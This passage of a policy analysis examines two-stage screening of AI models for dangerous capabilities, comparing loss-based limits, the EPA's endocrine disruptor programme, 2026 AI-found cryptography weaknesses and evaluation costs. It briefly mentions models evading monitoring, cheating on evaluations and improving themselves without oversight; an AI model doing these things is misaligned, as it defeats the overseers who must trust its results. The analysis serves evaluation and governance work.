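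Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. This weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute. It may be easy for a developer to count and for a cloud provider to verify, but everyone else has had to guess, and their overestimates made the laws seem to cover more than they did.

### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a different broad proxy with much heavier consequences. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. It comes from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over N tokens:

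Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Perplexity = e^Loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Unlike training compute, perplexity improves when algorithms do, so a threshold based on it should be less prone to the drift that has undermined the 10^26 compute threshold.

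As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the political case a week later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

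This breaks Heim and Koessler's rule, because a crude measure would hold up development until safeguards were ready, and a false alarm could delay an entire generation of harmless models. But the limit avoids the problem of coverage, because nobody has to guess which domain a model is dangerous in if the response is to get better at understanding and monitoring models in general. That response makes most sense for AI that improves itself without human oversight, a danger Kaplan also stresses. It would do less to stop someone using a model to make a new weapon, since monitoring helps only if the people watching can recognise what the user is making.

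### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index. OpenAI's models show larger gaps:

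| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

A developer could also change a model's loss without changing how capable the finished model is, by rearranging its training or the format of the evaluation. Even honest developers get figures that outsiders can't compare, because each measures loss with its own code. Mowshowitz points to differences in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 600. If one tokenizer cuts it into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.4, and the perplexities are 7.4 and 11. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would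 remove this discrepancy, but not those caused by testing on different text.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, where the limit does not apply. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous way to make progress, and would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

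Some replies to Kaplan's argument already existed when Kaplan wrote. Pachocki's limits would use other measurements as well as loss, so the figures for o1 and o3 count only against using loss alone. Mowshowitz concedes that loss misses "at least half the picture" but still finds it useful for following one company's models over time, which does not require comparable figures across companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. Kaplan's alternatives also have problems. One of them is likely to be imprecise, as shown by the dispute over whether Anthropic's research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97 or 2.

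Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, and neither side has an answer to this. Without such predictions, developers can't know where to set a limit. This matters less for a trigger, which developers can set low, than for a limit that halts progress, which has to be roughly right from the start. For the same reason, loss might work better as a supplement to compute in laws like SB 53, where a model that met either condition would be assessed. Companies would also have less incentive to game it, since they would save only the cost of the tests.

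## Endocrine disruptor screening: a tiered testing programme for chemicals

AI developers have screened models in two stages for only a few years, too short a time to show how well such screens work over the long term. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a two-stage screen in 1998, the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program, to look for chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise disturb hormones. The EPA took eleven years to order the first tests, and by mid-2021 no chemical had completed the second stage.

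Congress ordered the programme in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, as concern grew about such chemicals in food and water. The law required the EPA to test all pesticide chemicals for effects in humans similar to those of estrogen, and to start by August 1999. An advisory committee drawn from industry, government, universities and environmental groups recommended a two-tier design. On the committee's advice, the EPA extended the programme to cover effects on wildlife and on two more hormone systems, androgen and thyroid.

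### The two tiers

The first tier is a set of 11 short tests, called assays, that show whether a chemical can interact with any of the three hormone systems. Five use cells or tissues, for example to check whether the chemical binds to the estrogen receptor. The other six use live animals. Laboratories measure how the chemical affects puberty in rats, reproduction in fish and metamorphosis in tadpoles.

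Second-tier tests establish whether the interaction does harm, and at what dose. For estrogen and androgen effects in humans, the main test follows two generations of rats. Second-tier tests take longer because they cover critical stages of life and a broad range of doses. *Perils of paradigm*, a 2005 analysis of the programme's design, points out that toxicologists studying hormones can't assume, as they usually would, that a larger dose has a larger effect.

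A positive result in the first tier leads to more testing, not a ban. The EPA warns that such a result does not mean the agency has concluded that the chemical is an endocrine disruptor. A negative result in the second tier overrides a positive one in the first. Any restriction on the chemical has to come under other legal powers.

### Ten years of validation

The 1996 law required validated tests, so the EPA had to show that each assay was reliable and relevant. It wrote a protocol, refined it in one laboratory, checked whether other laboratories could reproduce the results and submitted the work to outside experts. It expected this to take at most two years. In 2001, to settle a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, it agreed to try to validate nearly all the first-tier assays by the end of 2003, but it did not finish until October 2009.

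In *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, traced the programme's delays. The EPA had hoped to validate the estrogen receptor binding assay from existing data, but an expert panel found the data insufficient, so it began a new study. That study ran into equipment failures, contract problems and laboratories that could not produce reasonable results. The EPA moved the completion date back in nine of eleven progress reports, by 54 months in total. A manager told the inspectors that programme staff had not understood how complex validation was until years after the settlement.

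The programme received $86.6 million from 1999 to 2009, before it had ordered any tests. That is about $1.7 million for each of the 52 chemicals that eventually went through the first tier. Manufacturers had to pay for the tests, and the government was unsure how much they would cost. In 2009 OMB, the White House budget office, asked the EPA to re-estimate the burden from companies' actual responses and to accept existing data in place of new tests as often as possible.

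### The first 52 chemicals

The EPA originally planned to choose the first chemicals using data on both exposure and biological effects. The automated methods that were supposed to supply the effects data were not ready, so it used exposure alone, through food, drinking water, homes and workplaces (Environmental Protection Network, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, 2019). It therefore listed chemicals because people were likely to encounter them, not because it had evidence that they were harmful. Manufacturers still worried that customers would stop buying the listed chemicals. The EPA thought this fear had no scientific basis, but it delayed the draft list partly because the public might misunderstand the list.

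The final list, published in 2009, had 67 chemicals. Cowles and Dix (2015), two EPA officials, report in *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* that the EPA sent 762 test orders, because each company that made or imported a chemical received its own. Most manufacturers of inert ingredients, the parts of a pesticide that do not kill the pest, left the pesticide market instead of testing. Seven inert ingredients and eight pesticides dropped out, which left 52 chemicals.

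| Step | Dates |
|---|---|
| Sending the test orders | October 2009 to February 2010 |
| Testing by manufacturers | Up to two years from each order |
| Reviewing the results of each assay | January 2012 to October 2013 |
| Weighing all the evidence on each chemical | November 2013 to December 2014 |
| Checking and revising the conclusions | January to June 2015 |

The EPA thus took longer to review the first-tier results than manufacturers were given to produce them. It found no evidence that 20 of the 52 chemicals interacted with any of the three hormone systems, according to eNewsPF. The other 32 showed potential interaction, but the EPA recommended second-tier tests for only 18 of them.

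### Disputes over what a positive means

The EPA said it already knew enough about the remaining 14 positives to conclude that they posed no risk. Cowles and Dix explain that the EPA had usually based its limits for human exposure on some other harm, such as liver or nerve damage, that occurred at much lower doses than the hormonal effects. More hormone testing would not have changed the limits. This argument holds only if the existing limits are strict enough, much as Anthropic's decision to skip an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on its safeguards.

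Some positives were also doubtful, because a very high dose can make an animal so ill that its hormones change as a side effect. In 2013 a scientific panel advised the EPA to give little if any weight to signs of hormone disruption in animals that the chemical had clearly poisoned. The EPA counted a drop of 10% or more in a mammal's body weight as a sign of poisoning.

*Hypothesis-driven weight of evidence evaluation indicates ethylbenzene lacks endocrine disruption potential*, a 2025 paper on an industrial chemical, contrasts the American programme with European rules. The EPA regulates risk, which depends on exposure, and does not label chemicals as endocrine disruptors. European regulators attach hazard labels, so similar evidence could lead to a warning in Europe while the EPA sees no need to act.

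### The second tier stalls

EPA staff recommended 23 second-tier studies for the 18 flagged pesticides, most of them on fish or amphibians. Six years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) reported in *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* that the EPA had not ordered any of the wildlife studies. The agency had ordered human-health studies for two pesticides but had received no data, and it had decided that three others no longer needed them.

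The first tier had also stopped. Congress had told the EPA to publish a second list and order tests on 25 chemicals from it each year from 2011. The EPA published the list of 109 chemicals in 2013 but had not ordered any tests by 2021. The number of registered pesticides had grown from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, and the 52 chemicals that had been tested were equal to about 4% of the 2020 total.

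The EPA failed to order even the 23 studies, and laboratory capacity does not explain why. Staff blamed a lack of support from earlier leaders, and one said those leaders had told them to act as if the programme had lost its funding. The programme had $7.5 million in 2021, enough for at least seven full-time staff, but employed about four.

The EPA also changed how it judged the first-tier results after seeing them. It re-examined the 17 pesticides for which staff had recommended wildlife tests, using a method that had not gone through public comment or outside scientific review, and provisionally concluded that none needed the tests. It did not apply the new method to the 35 chemicals it had already excused from the second tier. The inspectors rightly warned that this could look biased. Reassessing only the positives can remove false alarms but cannot find missed dangers. Anthropic's one-sided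 follow-up to its 2026 staff survey had the same flaw.

In its reply to the inspectors, the EPA maintained that it had made meaningful progress. It had collected laboratory data on estrogen and androgen activity for about 500 pesticide chemicals and had used hormone-related effects in risk assessments for over 100 pesticides. Between 1999 and 2009, ordinary pesticide reviews led the EPA to regulate 79 pesticides on the basis of hormonal effects, without help from the screening programme.

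### Computational screening

The programme covers about 10,000 chemicals. Screening them in batches of 52, at the pace of the first batch, would have taken the EPA about a thousand years. In 2012 the agency began moving to automated assays and computer models, and by 2015 Cowles and Dix were predicting that a "multi-century project" would take only years.

The estrogen model combines 18 automated assays into a score between 0 and 1. The assays detect activity at several points along the same biological pathway and use different technologies, so a fault in one is less likely to affect the rest. *Using in Vitro High Throughput Screening Assays to Identify Potential Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, a 2012 study, tested how well such assays predicted the results of older assays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.91 for the relevant estrogen assays and 0.92 for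 the androgen ones.

Cowles and Dix report that the later estrogen model agreed completely with the first-tier estrogen results for the original chemicals. But those chemicals had little or no estrogen activity, so the comparison mainly shows that the model rarely gives false positives. We can learn little from it about how many disruptors the model would miss. Better evidence comes from 45 reference chemicals with known effects, on which the model did at least as well as existing methods. The older binding assay, despite years of validation, gave unexpected results for 35% of the 23 reference chemicals tested with it.

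The EPA now accepts the estrogen model in place of three first-tier assays and a similar androgen model in place of a fourth. It has scores for over 1,800 chemicals. The faster screen covers the hormone systems that were easiest to automate, but the EPA still has no validated model for the thyroid. All 18 of the pesticides it flagged in 2015 had shown potential interaction with the thyroid system, which produced more positives among them than any other hormone system.

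### Rebuilding the programme

In October 2023 the EPA announced a new plan in the Federal Register, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023). The agency would focus on human health and conventional pesticides, and would sort 403 pending reviews of existing pesticides by what it already knew about their estrogen and androgen effects. Most of these reviews cover a single active ingredient.

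| Existing evidence | Reviews | EPA's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate long-term reproduction study | 86 | No further estrogen or androgen tests |
| Model shows activity (Group 1) | 30 | Demand more data first |
| No model score (Group 2) | 126 | Look for existing data, then demand more where needed |
| Model shows no activity (Group 3) | 161 | Deal with any gaps during regular reviews |

A negative score from the model lowers a pesticide's priority but does not clear it. The EPA said it was working in groups because its resources were limited and because demanding hundreds of tests at once could overwhelm the laboratories.

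Manufacturers of Group 1 pesticides can run the five remaining first-tier assays relevant to estrogen and androgen effects in humans, or go straight to a long-term reproduction study. They can also ask for a waiver or cite existing data. The EPA had hoped to send its demands for these data in spring 2024. It sent them for 24 chemicals between September and November of that year, and in December it settled a lawsuit over its slow progress (EPA, 2025). In August 2026 the programme's web page, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*, still had "Rebuilding" as its main heading and linked to status pages for all three groups.

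### What carries over to AI models

The EPA had much less trouble getting data when a company could not sell its product without them. For over a decade it has routinely received long-term reproduction studies for new conventional pesticides, because it rejects applications that lack one or equivalent data. The second tier is in effect compulsory for these products, so the EPA no longer needs the first. But 317 of the 403 older cases, which involved pesticides already on the market, lacked such a study. A positive first-tier result did not force companies to stop selling these pesticides while the EPA decided what to do.

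This suggests that a developer should finish the follow-up assessment before it releases a flagged model. The queue of pesticides led to years of waiting, but a queue of unreleased models would give companies a reason to shorten the assessment or interpret the trigger in their own favour. The EPA replaced its criteria after seeing the results, so fixing criteria in advance helps only if assessors cannot do the same. The weak point in the EPA's programme was the step between a positive result and the order for the next test.

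AI evaluators cannot copy the EPA's approach to validation, because a benchmark that took ten years to validate would probably be saturated before anyone could use it. OpenAI set the provisional threshold for its coronavirus test much more quickly, but nobody knows its error rate. Checking a new test against cases with known answers, as the EPA did with its reference chemicals, is a more realistic goal for AI than full validation across many laboratories.

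Results for chemicals also stay useful for longer than results for AI models. A pesticide's chemistry does not change, so the EPA can still use a sound study from 2012 and build up a permanent store of data. A model may gain new tools or further training within months, and its successor needs a new assessment unless the two are similar enough for evaluators to reuse the old one. A model's results also depend on how skilfully someone prompts it, a problem that chemical tests do not have.

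The largest difference is that Congress had named the type of harm before the EPA designed any tests. The first tier tests directly for interaction with particular hormones, which makes it more like OpenAI's biology tests than a general science benchmark. Its record therefore can't show whether a broad research proxy would help find dangers that nobody has described. Even for the named harm, the tests covered only three hormone systems, which the EPA chose because they were among the best studied of roughly 50 known vertebrate hormones. Its scientific advisers cautioned against adding more until researchers understood them better. A chemical that disrupts one of the other hormones could therefore pass the first tier.

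## The cryptography findings of 2026: a domain assessed after the discovery

The lists of dangers that AI developers work from also have gaps. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is not among the dangers that Microsoft and OpenAI track, Anthropic's examples of key research domains, or the four risks that signatories of the European code must always assess. Yet in 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI found new weaknesses in cryptography, including in systems that protect the internet.

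The closest listed domain is cyberattacks. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, and breaking a cipher might count as one. But the tests behind OpenAI's decision on Astra covered flaws in particular software and hardware. A program without such flaws can still rely on encryption that is mathematically weaker than expected.

### What the lattice attack does

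Much of today's encryption depends on problems such as factoring large numbers, which future quantum computers should solve far faster than ordinary ones. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to a press release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Lattice cryptography is a leading replacement. It hides secrets in grids with many dimensions, which are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, has based two standards on it: ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use to sign data so that others can check where it came from.

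Both standards use module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient but may also help an attacker. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a set of results found by an internal Claude model. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. It can still be slower than older attacks at the sizes people use. In a made-up example, an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²), where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1,280. At n = 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4,096 steps and the new one takes 2^2,880.

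In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is always 256. The stronger versions are made by adding components, not enlarging them, so they do not move into the range where the new attack does well. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that attacking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also explains that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

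The attack weakens one reason for trusting the standards, because enlarging their components would increase security much more slowly than experts had believed. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or otherwise, on mainstream unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them.

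### Two weeks of expert review

Anthropic shared the results with several members of the CIRG panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG has 21 members, most of them at universities, who serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. The group does not explain on its website how it formed or whether Anthropic was involved. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported its launch on 29 November, when people online were already speculating that AI had broken a major form of encryption. The assessment came out the next day, together with Anthropic's papers.

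The panel advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Delay would leave them with older systems that an attacker could break with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack needs. The panel also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and urged NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

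On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

### The unpublished findings

The more alarming discoveries concern older cryptography, and the companies have not published them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

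The public learned of this on 2 December. The NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Faisal (2026) reported in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the Financial Times attributed the NSA's warning to the unpublished work, not the lattice papers.

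NIST's reassurance the next day was therefore more limited than it seemed. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms and appeared to address only the published research. Outsiders had to guess which algorithms were affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems behind secure websites, were affected. Others inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem was in a widely used kind of elliptic curve.

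Faisal relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography work and limit anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a later Reuters story, which dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November and lists OpenAI as having paused too. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had complied. Whatever work Anthropic paused, it still shared and published the lattice results in November.

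Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models" and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

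The NSA may go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who describe plans for sweeping restrictions. In Faisal's summary, researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be less able to use AI to search for weaknesses.

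### Whether earlier results could have been the trigger

A broad mathematics score would have flagged these models easily, but follow-up tests limited to listed dangers, as Microsoft's are, could still have missed cryptanalysis.

New mathematical discoveries would have given evaluators a clearer reason to examine cryptography. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. CIRG mentions that this has already led to new attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's, that run slightly faster than exponential time on ordinary computers. But an evaluator who waited for the refutation before testing for cryptographic ability would have started months after the companies began talking to the NSA.

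The best warning came from cryptography itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. It covered seven of AES-128's ten scrambling rounds and needed an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026). Neither attack affected any system in use.

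As part of the same project, Anthropic and three universities built CryptanalysisBench, which directly tests how well language models can break codes. At least one company was therefore measuring this ability months before the November papers, whether or not its framework listed the domain. According to the joint statement, both companies do such testing before release.

The episode is an imperfect test of the case for broad research proxies, because code-breaking is an old and obvious use of mathematics and nobody needed a high general score to think of it. The frameworks lacked a commitment to test for it and a rule for acting on the results. A weapon based on some obscure part of chemistry would be a harder case, because there might be no team already looking for it.

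### Fast review and voluntary disclosure

One could argue from these events that formal triggers are unnecessary when competent experts are available. The panel reviewed a difficult result in only two weeks, and its answer was more informative than a pass or fail on a preset test. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme 17 hours after the attack became public, although according to the vendor newsletter Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic had told them in June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics. On this view, a rule written in 2025 would probably have named the wrong tests and added little besides paperwork.

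However, cryptography is unusually well suited to this kind of response. Its experts can check an attack by reading a proof and estimating how much computation the attack requires, and they already have public standards to compare it with. A suspected biological weapon can't be checked this way, and circulating the details among 21 specialists to find out whether it works would be reckless.

The other reading is that the experts could act only because the companies chose to look for weaknesses and report what they found. No public framework or law discussed so far clearly required Anthropic to give cryptographers the lattice results two weeks early. A company could have kept the results secret or never run the search, leaving outsiders nothing to review. Someone less concerned about harm might then have found the same weaknesses. The model's work on the research published in July cost only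 about $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, according to Willison (2026).

The second reading matters more for judging a screen. The speed of the review shows how good a follow-up assessment can be once it starts, but the purpose of a trigger is to make sure it starts. The first reading is also weaker because the findings are unpublished. The companies consulted government experts promptly, but independent cryptographers have not been able to publish an assessment, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

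The government may also have a trigger for testing that isn't public. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than is publicly known, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but regards the response to the encryption findings as smart and proactive. Outsiders don't know what leads the NSA to examine a model, so they can't tell whether it would have caught these weaknesses if the companies hadn't reported them.

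### What a screen would have had to specify

To do better, a two-stage screen would have needed a trigger that applied to internal models, because unreleased models made the discoveries. A test just before release would have come too late. One workable trigger would be a model's first new mathematical result that specialists consider worth publishing. The rule would also have to require evaluators to test cryptography next, beginning with the systems that most people rely on.

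It would also have had to set a minimum effort. Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours on the research that Anthropic published in July, and the main human contribution was encouraging it to keep going and to find something worth publishing. A few hours of benchmark questions might have made the same model look harmless. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, a report that a model found no weakness is hard to interpret.

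The capability threshold is harder to write. If it covered any new attack, it would have required stronger safeguards after the AES result, which threatened nobody. If it covered only practical breaks of systems in use, none of the published attacks would have met it, and the unpublished ones might not have either, even though they led governments to urge faster replacement of current encryption. A middle threshold would fit better, requiring the developer to restrict access and notify others of a credible new weakness in a widely used system before anyone can exploit it.

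The rule would then have to say whom to notify and how quickly. Telling only the government helps defenders less than telling the people who maintain the affected software, and the NSA has an interest in breaking codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian argues that cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk, and that NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government. A developer could at least agree in advance on a small group of independent cryptographers and a deadline for consulting them.

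Finally, developers testing a model's ability in cryptanalysis would need to restrict access to its work before the follow-up begins, when they do not yet know whether there is anything to protect. A successful test produces the attack itself, and anyone who steals the results can use or improve it. In biology, by contrast, an uplift study can measure how much a model helps without anyone making a pathogen.

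## What the two stages cost

Follow-up assessments cost more when evaluators must search hard for new attacks and outsiders must check the results. The main reason for screening in two stages is to avoid spending that money on every model. How much this saves depends on what each stage costs and how many models the first stage clears.

### The break-even point

Suppose evaluators have N models to assess. The first test costs c1 per model, and the follow-up covers k domains at a cost of c2 each. If the first test flags a share f of the models, then:

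Cost of a two-stage screen = N × c1 + f × N × k × c2

Cost of testing every model fully = N × k × c2

The screen is cheaper only if:

f < 1 − c1 / (k × c2)

The fraction c1 / (k × c2) is the cost of the first test divided by the cost of a full follow-up. If the first test costs 1% as much as the follow-up, the screen saves money as long as it clears more than 1% of the models.

In the earlier example, the first test flagged about 17 of 40 models. If this test costs $20,000 per model and each follow-up covers four domains at $500,000 per domain, evaluators would spend $0.8 million on the first stage and $34 million on follow-ups, or about $35 million in total. Testing all 40 models fully would cost $80 million. The screen would still save a little if it flagged 39 models. If it flagged all 40, as will eventually happen with a saturated benchmark or an outdated fixed score, the total would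 be $80.8 million, which is $0.8 million more than full testing without the screen.

### What a first test costs

Real first tests can cost less than $20,000. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, which was more than it had spent on that benchmark for any other model. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a price for the company's full Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks. Tests of agents vary more in price because an agent may take many steps on each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) list prices for several of them.

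| Test | What one evaluation involves | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 answers academic questions | $2,200 |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 takes ten benchmarks | $9,940 |
| GAIA | An agent attempts 165 general assistance tasks | $140 (median) to $2,829 (maximum) |
| MLE-Bench | An agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | An agent replicates 20 machine-learning papers | $9,500 |

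Most of these prices are for a single run, and the result of a single run can be misleading. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. Running PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000. That cost matters for a trigger based on AI research ability because PaperBench is much closer to real research than a set of questions is.

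Evaluators can save money by limiting how long a model reasons, but they may then clear a model that they should have flagged. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. The model produced 11 times as much output at the highest setting as at the lowest, and its index score rose from 58 to 66. The older Fable 5 scored 62 at its highest setting. A developer that compared the new model at its lowest setting with the old one at its highest would have concluded that the new model was less capable.

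Shortening benchmarks also saves computation. For question sets, researchers have cut computation 100- to 200-fold while keeping models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The shortened benchmarks still ranked agents well, but estimates of the agents' full scores became much less reliable when the agents ran on unfamiliar supporting software. A shortened benchmark is therefore better for checking whether a model has overtaken the leader than for checking whether it has reached a fixed pass mark like those in METR's template. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead predicts the outcome of an agent's attempt before it finishes. In tests on three benchmarks, this saved steps while preserving scores and rankings.

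The formula also leaves out the cost of creating the test. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Spread over 40 models, $2.9 million adds $72,500 per model. The cost per model is higher if a benchmark becomes too easy within months, because fewer models are tested on it. The EPA faced a much larger version of this problem in regulating chemicals, spending $86.6 million before it ordered its first tests.

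### What a follow-up costs

If the follow-up is also automated, screening may save very little. Suppose the follow-up consists of question sets in four domains, each costing $10,000 to run. A $10,000 first test would have to clear more than a quarter of the models to save money. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than the whole follow-up, so evaluators would do better to skip it and test every domain directly. Screening by general research ability saves the most when the follow-up needs a lot of human work.

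Expert red-teaming has no standard price, but five specialists working for two weeks at $200 an hour would cost about $80,000 per domain, not counting computing costs or the staff who organise the exercise.

Test materials can cost more than the specialists. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described an example in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it.

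Outside evaluators also have limited capacity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. METR gives the model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR skips some models. At this pace, one team would need 40 to 80 weeks to assess 40 models one after another, but only 17 to 34 weeks to assess the 17 flagged ones.

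### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study in a real laboratory is among the most realistic and expensive kinds of follow-up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could help beginners with the work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to METR, which worked on it with the research organisation Active Site.

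The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They received safety training but were not taught the techniques, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers.

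Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without them. The models may have helped with individual tasks. With them, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the evidence across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

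So few people finished that the main result could not rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a doubling is enough to make a model dangerous, this $1.9 million follow-up had a sensitivity of 0.36, less than half the figure assumed in the example. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people per group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That is more than four times as many as took part.

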